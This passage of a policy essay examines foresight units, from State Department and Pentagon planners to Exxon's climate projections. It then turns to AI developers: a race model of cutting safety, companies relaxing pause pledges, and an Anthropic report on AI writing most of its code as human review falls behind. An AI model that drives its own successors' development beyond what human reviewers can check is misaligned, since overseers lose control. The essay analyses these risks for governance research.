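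Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it. Part of the work went to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. It tried out technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. That team also writes two-page explainers, a sensible answer to the old complaint that assessments came too late. Several European parliaments copied the office and kept their versions after Congress closed it.

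### The three units compared

| | Policy Planning Staff | Office of Net Assessment | Office of Technology Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help the secretary of state see past current crises | Compare American military power with that of rivals | Give Congress its own technical advice |
| Access | Directly to one secretary, very uneven in practice | Directly to the defense secretary, also uneven | A board of twelve members, and committees |
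| Independence | Weak, because the secretary picks the director and the tasks | Fairly strong under one director for 41 years | Strong, with a balanced board and outside reviewers |
| Timeliness | Good on current decisions, at some cost to the long view | Studies rarely had a deadline | Often too late for the bill at hand |
| What outsiders can check | Papers released decades later | Very little | Almost everything |
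| Survival | Still working after 79 years | Closed in 2025, reportedly revived at a lower rank | Without funding since 1995 |

The unit with the least independence has survived the longest. The other two each closed within a year of a change in political control, and neither closure saved much money. Krepinevich notes that people in the Pentagon would call the Office of Net Assessment's budget "budget dust". A small office is easy to close because few people notice its absence at first. A foresight unit inside a company could also be closed after a change of chief executive or a bad quarter, however good its work had been.

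Units with more access tend to have less independence, though the trade-off may be weaker than the table suggests. Andrew Marshall had both for long periods because he stayed in his post for four decades and kept his reports private. Few organisations could plan for that, since it depended on his health and on successive defence secretaries choosing not to replace him.

### What memos and memoirs can prove

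A surviving memo shows what planners recommended and when, but not whether anyone read it or whether it changed what the reader did. Good evidence of influence would also include a record of what the decision-maker intended beforehand and a distinctive feature of the memo that reappears in the decision.

In early 2003, a member of the Policy Planning Staff wrote a paper proposing that the United States encourage China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international system. Senior officials ignored it. After a change of personnel in January 2005, the same person resubmitted the paper, and Robert Zoellick, the new deputy secretary, adopted the idea. The paper had not changed, so its quality cannot explain the different outcomes. This account comes from Stephen Krasner, who was the staff's director when the idea took hold, and a new phrase is a much smaller achievement than a new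 policy. Still, the case is a good argument for keeping old papers and resubmitting them when officials change.

Archives also contain little evidence of some kinds of influence. Drezner argues that planning can work through the habits of thought it encourages and through the planners themselves, whom leaders may consult when something unexpected happens. Participants describe this influence in their memoirs, but they write years later, when they know how events turned out and which decisions they would like to be associated with.

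Another reason the famous successes are a biased sample is that a unit's supporters remember the warnings that came true. If a unit makes 40 bold warnings over several decades, each with only a 5% chance of coming true, it still has an 87% chance of being right at least once. One would need to see all 40 to judge the unit's skill. The choice of units is biased too, because historians write far more about Kennan's staff than about the planning offices that came and went in the Treasury and elsewhere in the Pentagon.

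Even the list of successes depends on who writes it. Histories of the Policy Planning Staff often count the creation of NATO as a success, though Kennan opposed it. They less often mention the State Department's *Policy Planning Staff Memorandum* of 1948, which proposed covert political warfare against the Soviet Union. The National Security Council authorised covert operations that June, so the memorandum was influential, but Kennan came to regret it.

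A new unit could collect better evidence from its first day with little effort. Before executives read a paper, the unit could ask them to write down what they plan to do, then record what they did six months later. It would have to keep the papers that changed nothing, including those that turned out to be wrong.

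## What happened when developers foresaw harm from their own work?

A foresight unit at an AI developer has to study what its own employer is building, whereas planners at the State Department and the Pentagon mostly studied other countries. The unit's most useful finding might be that its employer should slow down. Four older cases resemble this situation: the scientists who built the atomic bomb, Exxon's climate researchers, the Human Genome Project's ethics programme, and the scenario planners at Shell.

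Warnings can fail because people don't see the danger, because they don't tell anyone who could respond, or because the people they tell don't act. Each failure needs a different remedy. Better forecasters, for example, won't help a company whose directors already believe the forecast but don't act on it.

### The Franck Report

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, formed the Interim Committee to advise on the use of the atomic bomb. On 1 June it recommended bombing Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The next day Arthur Compton, who directed the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, told his scientists what the committee had concluded. They decided on their own initiative to write a "second opinion", according to the US Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*. Seven scientists led by the physicist James Franck finished it by 11 June.

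*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics. It also predicted that an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the atomic bomb. Other nations, it estimated, might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level.

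The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, so the central forecast was very good. Some of the committee's other forecasts were worse. It expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years, but the first test, five weeks later, was about that powerful. Its members worked in Chicago and probably knew little about bomb design at Los Alamos. They also doubted that fear of retaliation would prevent a surprise attack, and thought the only alternative to international control was to disperse America's cities and industries. The United States never dispersed them, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

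Franck's committee thought an early surprise attack with the bomb would be a mistake, whether or not international control was likely. If control was possible, the committee wanted the United States to first show the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island. If control was unlikely, it wanted the country to delay even a demonstration, to lengthen its lead.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him the secretary was out of town, so Franck left the report with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton had attached a note objecting that the scientists had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next. He still urged Stimson to study the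 report, according to the National Security Archive.

Compton also sat on the Interim Committee's scientific panel, with Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, so he helped to answer the warning he had delivered and criticised. The panel's reply, dated 16 June, did not mention Franck's report by name. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote, "We can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war." They saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, though they wanted to tell Russia, France and China about the weapon first. They also said they had no special competence in political or military problems.

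At a committee meeting on 31 May, Lawrence himself had suggested a demonstration. The others feared that the bomb might fail, or that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area. On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its recommendation. Five days later one of Stimson's assistants sent him a summary of Franck's arguments, but nobody knows whether he read the report itself.

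Even if the aide had let Franck meet Stimson, the decision probably wouldn't have changed. The meeting would have given Stimson a clearer account of the case for a demonstration, but officials already accepted much of Franck's forecast. Most of those at the 31 May meeting conceded that the American monopoly could not last long, and the committee put the country's lead over the Soviet Union in production plants at three to ten years. The officials disagreed with Franck about what to do, partly because they gave more weight to ending the war quickly. It is also unclear whether a demonstration would have prevented the arms race, since Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the project.

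The scientists also needed the government's permission to tell the public. They got it in early 1946, after censors had cut several passages with no military value. In one cut sentence, the scientists said they feared that an unannounced attack would make other nations see the United States as a new Germany. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) describes deciphering most of that sentence from a heavily crossed-out copy in the National Archives.

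AI developers face a different kind of decision from the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who built a weapon for a war already under way and had to decide within weeks. An AI company makes many release decisions and can often restrict a model after release. Its employees can also resign and speak publicly with much less risk of prosecution, although confidentiality agreements and trade secrets still limit what they can say.

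### Exxon's climate projections

Exxon's warnings about global warming reached the top of the company. In July 1977, James Black, one of its scientists, briefed the Management Committee. A 1982 projection came from technology forecasting by Exxon's Corporate Planning Department, work much like that of a modern foresight unit. The projection went to many Exxon managers in a briefing marked proprietary.

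Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), checked this work against what happened. They found 16 temperature projections, dated between 1977 and 2003, in 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers. Exxon's scientists modelled 12 of these, mostly with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

The study used two tests. The simpler one compared projected and observed warming per decade, up to 2019 at the latest. But a projection can get the physics right and still miss because people burned more or less fuel than its makers assumed. The second test therefore compared how strongly temperature responded to radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the climate system. It used the quantity

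implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing),

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from observations included zero.

Several projections appeared on the same graph, so the researchers counted the results in two ways. The headline range of 63% to 83% comes from these four counts:

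| Test | Every projection counted | Each graph or table counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Warming per decade | 10 of 16 (63%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Warming relative to forcing | 12 of 16 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

A wide range is hard to contradict, so this kind of test favors vague projections and can fail precise ones that are nearly right. The 1982 projection narrowly failed on warming per decade, yet it had a skill score of 82%, where 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's 16 projections were about as accurate as those from outside the company, with an average skill score of 67%, against 69% for 18 academic and government projections. Exxon's scientists expected an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, and the outside scientists expected 0.19°C.

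In public, however, Exxon's leaders cast doubt on climate models. A 1988 internal memo had proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. Exxon's scientists had acknowledged uncertainty about how much warming to expect, but never suggested there might be none. InsideClimate News, whose reporters uncovered many of the documents, found that Exxon cut back its carbon dioxide research in the late 1980s and then lobbied against action on emissions.

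ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. According to Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming*, company spokesman Todd Spitler said that Exxon's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong. He pointed out that its research had led to more than 50 peer-reviewed publications. His reply fairly answers any claim that Exxon had secret knowledge of climate change, since governments could read much the same science elsewhere, but it doesn't explain why two chief executives dismissed methods that their own scientists used successfully.

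Supran and colleagues have interests too. Two of them have given expert help in climate lawsuits, and a law firm suing oil companies paid Oreskes for three and a half hours of consulting in 2017. Their funders included the Rockefeller Family Fund, a public critic of ExxonMobil. These ties matter more for the claim that the company set out to mislead people than for the accuracy figures, which others can check against public documents and temperature records.

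Ed Garvey, who measured carbon dioxide for Exxon in the late 1970s, said that managers left his team free to do good science but that the board did not listen. The board may instead have listened and decided that the harm would fall on other people, many years later. An outsider can't tell which happened from the projections alone, but the second possibility is more worrying for anyone designing a foresight unit.

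Harm from AI is harder to forecast than global warming was for Exxon's scientists, who worked from well-understood physics in which one quantity, carbon dioxide, drove most of the result. Nobody has a comparable model of what an AI system will be able to do in three years or how people will use it. AI developers also warn the public about their technology, unlike Exxon in the 1990s, though a company can talk about distant catastrophes and still play down a fault in the product it sells today.

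### The Human Genome Project's ethics programme

In 1988 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, took charge of genome research at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and promised to spend part of the budget on studying the work's consequences. The NIH set aside 3% at first and later 5%, while the Department of Energy, its partner in the Human Genome Project, contributed about 3% of its own genome budget. From 1990 this money paid for research into ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI).

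Researchers in the programme foresaw that employers and insurers might use genetic tests against healthy people. They also correctly expected tests for some diseases to arrive long before treatments. Their prediction about discrimination is harder to judge because documented cases have been rare. In one, the railway company BNSF paid $2.2 million in 2002 to settle a federal case over secret genetic testing of employees who had reported wrist injuries.

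The programme produced hundreds of studies, along with teaching materials and policy proposals. In 1995 its working group and a breast cancer organisation recommended barring health insurers from using genetic information to refuse cover or raise prices. Congress passed a law along these lines, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, in 2008, 18 years after the programme began and five years after scientists completed the project. The law does not cover life insurance. Patient groups and members of Congress had also campaigned for it, so the programme deserves only part of the credit.

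Critics complained early on that ELSI had no route into policy. It awarded grants to scholars, who published their findings, but no official had to respond. In 1992 a House of Representatives committee called for an independent body to turn such work into policy. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the programme's working group, later wrote that Watson had told her he wanted a group that would talk and never get anything done. This is one person's recollection, and Watson may have been joking, but the lack of a route into policy would have served that aim.

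A defender could answer that scholars who depend on grants from scientists should not also write the rules for those scientists. The arrangement left the scholars free to publish, and the fixed share protected their work from being cut first in a bad year. But ethics funding grew only when the genome budget grew, so its recipients had little reason to ask whether the project was moving too fast.

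An AI developer could copy the genome project's budget rule for a foresight unit more easily than it could copy the project's circumstances. A developer that spent $10 billion a year on research would set aside 3%, or $300 million, far more than thirty people could use. But the genome project was publicly funded and had no product to sell, and Congress could restrain insurers without slowing the sequencing. By contrast, many safeguards against AI harms would delay or restrict the developer's own product.

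### Shell's scenarios before the oil shock

Consultants like to cite Shell's scenario planning as a success. In the early 1970s, a small group under Pierre Wack, a French planner in the company's London office, studied the future of oil prices for Shell's top managers. Most of the industry expected cheap oil and steady growth in demand. Wack's group noticed that some producing countries would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, which gave those countries good reason to leave oil in the ground and wait for higher prices.

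The group presented its scenarios to the managing directors in September 1972. It expected a sharp price rise by about 1975, when the oil companies' agreements with producers were due for renegotiation. War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, and by January the official price of oil had roughly quadrupled. The planners were right about the pressure on prices but did not predict the war or the date.

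In two articles in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, Wack explained why managers had listened. His group's first scenarios only combined obvious uncertainties, which didn't help managers make decisions. For the later ones, the planners studied what the managers already believed. They then showed that business could continue as usual only if several unlikely things happened together, such as large new oil discoveries and producers willing to pump whatever consumers wanted. Wack called these "miracles", and managers who wanted to keep their old plans now had to argue that they would happen. By his account, Shell then slowed its investment in refineries and made them more flexible, so it suffered less than its rivals when demand fell.

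Much of this comes from the planners themselves. Another well-known account, *The Art of the Long View* (1991), is by Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario work in the 1980s and then sold scenario planning to other companies. Nobody knows what Shell would have done without Wack. He estimated that no more than about a third of the company's important decision centres had really acted on the scenarios, which makes the rest of his account more believable. James Akins, a US State Department official, also warned of an oil crisis, in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1973. Shell also made poor investments in these years, including a costly partnership with Gulf Oil in nuclear reactors.

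Shell is also a weak guide to AI because Wack's group was studying a danger to the company, not harm from its products. If he was right, Shell would save money by following his advice. Supran and colleagues note that Shell has known about potential human-caused warming since at least the 1980s. Shell was well known for its foresight at the time, but this knowledge did not lead it to stop expanding oil production.

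### Where the warnings stopped

| | Seeing | Telling | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report | Right about the arms race, less so about deterrence | Reached officials late and with a critical cover note | Officials rejected the advice |
| Exxon | As accurate as outside science | Reached senior managers, while the company told the public that the science was doubtful | The company cut its research and fought limits on emissions |
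| Genome project | Right about the kind of harm, unsure of its scale | Open publication, with no official required to respond | Partial protection in law after 18 years |
| Shell | Right about prices, not about the date | Planners worked directly with managers | Some decisions changed, by the planners' own account |

These cases, like the famous successes of the planning units, are a biased sample. When nobody foresees a harm, there is no memo to find, so the table makes foresight look easier than it is. Four cases are also too few to show how often a correct warning succeeds.

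They do suggest that the cost of acting, and who bears it, affects whether an organisation listens. Shell's managers could protect their profits by believing Wack, whereas Exxon's would have had to accept limits on their main product for the benefit of people who were mostly not customers or shareholders. An AI developer's foresight unit should therefore expect leaders to be more receptive to advice on protecting the company's models from theft than to advice on limiting a profitable use of them. The unit should record acceptance of low-cost and high-cost advice separately, because its overall acceptance rate could be high even if leaders rejected all the high-cost advice.

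## Can a developer predict its own behaviour?

A record of which advice leaders accept would also help a foresight unit with the harder task of forecasting what its own company will do. A frontier AI developer's choices can largely determine whether its model causes harm, so forecasting the harm partly means forecasting the company's behaviour. Exxon's scientists, by contrast, could project global warming without predicting Exxon's conduct, because one company's emissions made little difference to the total.

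### Forecasts that change what happens

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because depositors rush to take out their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A developer's foresight unit could start one by warning that a rival will launch a powerful model in March. If the developer then moves its own launch forward to February, and the rival hears of this and hurries too, the warning has helped cause a race.

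A forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it. If the unit warns that a safeguard will be late and managers respond by adding engineers, the safeguard may be ready on time. The unit then has a wrong forecast on its record, even though it did its job.

Suppose a company has promised a safeguard for its next model. A serious incident is 2% likely if it keeps the promise and 15% likely if it doesn't. Leaders take the promise more seriously when the unit reports a higher risk, so the chance that they keep it is 40%, plus five percentage points for each percentage point of risk reported.

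| Risk the unit reports | Chance that leaders keep the promise | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 8.5% |
| 5.9% | About 70% | 5.9% |
| 12% | 100% | 2% |

Only a report of about 5.9% would be right. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it, if a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome. But the unit would get the safest result by falsely reporting 12%. This would work only until leaders noticed that its warnings never came true.

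### Optimism and deference

Staff also tend to believe their own organisation's plans. People estimate how long a job will take by imagining its steps, and ignore how long similar jobs took before. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56. When asked to assume that everything went badly, they still predicted an average of only 49 days.

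A planned safeguard has an owner, a budget and a date, but the company's schedule leaves out the things that will delay it. The usual remedy is to check how often the company has kept similar promises on time.

It is uncomfortable for employees to forecast whether their own leaders will keep a commitment. An analyst who puts the chance of compliance at 70% is telling the superiors who decide her pay that there is a 30% chance they will break their word. One forecast of OpenAI's behaviour came from twelve former employees. They argued in an April 2025 court brief that the company would have more incentive to cut corners on safety if it completed a planned restructuring, according to Liberal.gr, a Greek site relaying TechCrunch.

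Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives staff an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches and promises to protect them from retaliation. It also rules out contract terms that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These protections help someone who has seen a breach more than an analyst who only expects one, because the analyst has nothing to report yet.

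### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome given that a named actor makes a particular choice. It lets the analyst estimate the danger without predicting whether leaders will keep their word. In the example, the unit forecasts a probability of 2% if the company keeps its promised safeguards and 15% if it does not. The unit can give both figures without accusing anyone. Such forecasts are also less likely to become wrong because leaders react to them. Leaders may keep the promise after seeing the 15% figure, but that would not make breaking it any safer.

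The unit can then combine them with *c*, the chance that the company complies:

overall risk = *c* × 2% + (1 − *c*) × 15%.

| Chance of compliance | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 70% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 8.5% |
| 0% | 15.0% |

A unit that assumes full compliance reports a 2% risk. At 70% compliance, the risk is 5.9%. About three-quarters of that risk comes from cases in which the company breaks its promise, so refining the 2% figure would hardly improve the forecast.

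Companies don't break promises at random, though. A company that drops a safeguard because a rival is about to overtake it is probably rushing its tests as well, so some of the 15% may come from the rush. The unit should therefore say whether its estimate assumes that leaders cancel the safeguard and change nothing else, or that they cancel it under the conditions in which leaders usually cancel safeguards. Leaders can use the first estimate to judge how much the safeguard is worth, but the second is the one that belongs in the formula.

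Scoring is also difficult because, if the company keeps its promise, nobody learns whether 15% was a good estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

### Evidence about compliance

The unit can start with the company's record. Suppose it finds 20 earlier safety promises with deadlines, 14 of which the company met. That is a rate of 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The overall risk would then be between about 4% and 9%, which is a rough range but more informative than 2%.

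Some of the records already exist. At OpenAI, a unit could count how often leaders rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice and note how close each rejection was to a launch. Anthropic gives its board quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches, and about once a year it pays an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review excludes substantive outcomes, so a company that published every document on time could pass even if it had never delayed a model.

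Promises that cost money to keep are better evidence. A unit should give more weight to OpenAI's training pauses and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra than to a dozen punctual reports, though both the pauses and the decision followed visible failures. OpenAI also admits in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its new requirements slow its releases.

A company can also change a promise before it falls due, and a count of breaches won't include such changes. In May 2025, the month it switched on its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard they had to meet. It had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats the protections had to cover, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting round the model's filters, not from a few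 employees stealing the model. That may be right, but a forecaster who had relied on the broader standard would have been wrong.

Some amendments add obligations. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews. The unit should measure compliance against the policy as it stood on the day of the forecast, whether later amendments tighten or loosen it.

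### The race model

How likely a developer is to comply also depends on its competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of why rivals cut back on safety.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

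Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning, compared with losing to an equally careful rival, is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if the team wins, which comes to *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

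or at full safety if *µ* is at least *en*. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It improves when *µ* is large, because skill then counts for more than shortcuts.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
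|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, more information can make a disaster more likely in the model. A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead, whereas one that knows nothing about capabilities has less reason to take the risk. Teams with no information are always at least as safe as the others. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

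This is another reason for a foresight unit to be wary of net assessments of rival developers. But the result concerns only information about capabilities. Every team in the model already knows exactly how dangerous each shortcut is, so the result doesn't apply to research that uncovers a new danger.

Armstrong and colleagues list several refinements they left out of their model, including teams with different levels of enmity and a race that unfolds over time. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019) later argued that customers, courts and regulators can punish unsafe products, which gives competing developers a reason for caution that is missing from the model. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of an AI race could encourage developers to cut corners, whether or not a race exists. If so, discussing the model could make the behaviour it predicts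 more likely.

The model also has a single finishing line, which fits 2026 badly. Several companies have powerful AI models, and one that falls a month behind can still sell its products. A developer can also do harm without winning, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. The pledge always had an exception. According to GovAI, this began as a narrow clause about an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened it, letting Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February 2026.

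Anthropic's main reason resembles the race model. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. GovAI adds that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold if doing so would trigger a pause. A foresight unit would face similar pressure if its findings could stop a project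 automatically.

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it is keeping catastrophic risk under control. Both promises depend on Anthropic's own judgement of its rivals. If its staff forecast that a competitor is close behind, the first promise no longer applies. The company says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

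GovAI sets out the case against the change. Without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible alarm, unlike a published report, and other companies may copy the weaker commitment without the new reports that came with it. If the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should also be campaigning harder for regulation. Overall, GovAI is still fairly favourable, because it prefers an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep and had already thought a pause unlikely.

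That last judgement is an estimate of compliance. Nobody can now find out how accurate it was, but the effect of ending the promise depends heavily on it. With the invented figures above, ending a promise that leaders had a 10% chance of keeping raises the risk from 13.7% to 15%, while ending one they had a 70% chance of keeping raises it from 5.9% to 15%.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI had given itself similar flexibility in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) said the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's, though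 the announcement does not specify.

OpenAI describes the clause as a response to shifts in the frontier. The best defence of the clause is the marginal-risk argument that Anthropic allows.

The competitor clause drew immediate criticism, Fortune (2025) reported. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments, though he cited a different change, the end of required safety tests for fine-tuned models. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch called the new version clearer but not "much of a commitment", because the framework rarely states how certain OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. The competitor clause has the same weakness, because OpenAI decides for itself what counts as a meaningful increase in risk. Outsiders can easily check only the public acknowledgement.

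The two companies' policies could both remain strict if each company tried to stay as strict as the other. A careless third developer would cause more trouble, since both companies could then cite its behaviour as a reason to relax their policies.

The race model fits OpenAI's clause better than it fits the company's conduct in 2026. OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for rivals to do the same. But the training pauses lasted only days or weeks, so they are weak evidence of what the company would do if a safeguard took a year to build. The clause may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the whole framework.

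### What insiders know, and who can check it

Outsiders could estimate a developer's compliance with less embarrassment, but they know much less about its models. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute published some of this inside knowledge. *When AI builds itself* describes how much Anthropic's models already speed up the company's own research. This trend could end in recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor.

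| Finding | Evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The length of task that models can complete doubles about every four months | METR's tests | Outside researchers, at least for public models |
| Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026 | Anthropic's code records | People with access to those records |
| Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 points in six months | Staff sessions, with a Claude model as judge | People with access to the sessions |
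| Staff produce about four times as much with AI | Median estimate in a poll of 130 research staff | Nobody directly, because it compares their work with what they might have done without AI |
| Claude chose a better next step than the researcher in 64% of cases | 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour, again with a Claude model as judge | People with access to the sessions |

Anthropic acknowledges several of these limits. It expects the true productivity gain was somewhat lower than the staff estimate. The 64% figure comes from moments Anthropic chose when the researchers had gone wrong, so it doesn't show that the model had better judgement than they did overall. Anthropic adds in a footnote that at 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

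An outsider would not have known to ask for that second figure and could not have calculated it. The published version of METR's later review omits most of its best evidence, so readers of the June report still have to trust Anthropic for most of the internal figures.

Anthropic has an interest in figures that show fast progress, because they help it sell Claude and support the institute's argument that the world needs a way to slow AI development. The unflattering details are therefore more credible. One is that staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Human review is a safeguard, and an outside forecaster might have assumed that it was keeping up.

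Since July, Anthropic has guaranteed at least 200 employees access to the complete version of its Risk Reports. Before that, it shared the complete version with all staff who had regular clearance. A foresight unit within the company but outside that group would lose part of the advantage of working there.

The June report contains little about how Anthropic might behave. Anthropic writes that the future depends on whether the trend continues and "what we choose to do if it does", but its three scenarios differ mainly in how far the trend continues. In the first, progress stalls; in the second, AI does most of the research under human direction; in the third, AI builds its own successors. None describes a developer that abandons a safety promise under pressure.

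The report includes one conditional forecast of Anthropic's own conduct. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that everyone could verify. The report gives no probability, and the verification systems don't yet exist, so nobody can test the forecast soon.

A company's foresight unit could use unpublished results to estimate the 2% and the 15%, while outsiders who don't depend on the company's leaders estimate the 70%. The outsiders would need a full record of the company's past promises, including those it amended, but not access to its models.

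## What foresight units have AI developers built?

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a unit that could in principle use unpublished results to forecast risk. The Anthropic Institute dates from March 2026 and OpenAI's Strategic Futures team from July, so neither has much of a record yet. There is more evidence about OpenAI's earlier units, mostly about how they ended.

OpenAI's technical safety teams do different work from these foresight units, though news coverage often groups them together. Superalignment, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 and closed within a year, looked for technical ways to control AI far more intelligent than people. The Preparedness team works on the dangerous capabilities that the company's safety framework covers. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (August 2026) listed the departures of the heads of ethics and safety systems alongside the chief futurist's,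 though only the futurist's job was foresight.

OpenAI had also just put its safety teams under its vice-president of research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly", according to a Wired report relayed in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The reorganization may help release teams get involved earlier, but it doesn't give anyone the job of looking beyond the next few models.

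### Early forecasting and AGI Readiness

OpenAI had a Foresight Team before it sold a chatbot. The team's two best-known papers measured trends in AI, as team researcher Danny Hernandez explained in 80,000 Hours' *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*. One found that the largest training runs used about 300,000 times more computation than in 2012. The other found that better algorithms had made AI systems 25 times more efficient at the same tasks. Multiplied together, these gains imply a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective computing power. The lead-time rule depends on trends like these.

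Daniel Kokotajlo later worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI, according to the AI Futures Project, which he now directs. He published his best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, after leaving OpenAI.

The AGI Readiness team came closer to being a full foresight unit. It advised OpenAI on the company's own capacity to handle increasingly powerful AI and on the world's readiness for it, according to Newsio's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns* (2024). In October 2024 its head, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was closing the team. The economic researchers moved under the company's new chief economist, Quartz reported, and the others went to various teams.

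OpenAI said it supported Brundage's plan to do independent policy research, but the public account of what happened to his team came from Brundage himself. He thought he had done what he came to do and would have more impact outside the company. According to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*, he also said that he hadn't had time for several important research topics and found it hard to be impartial inside the company. His lack of time suggests that current business took up much of his week, even though his team's job was to think ahead.

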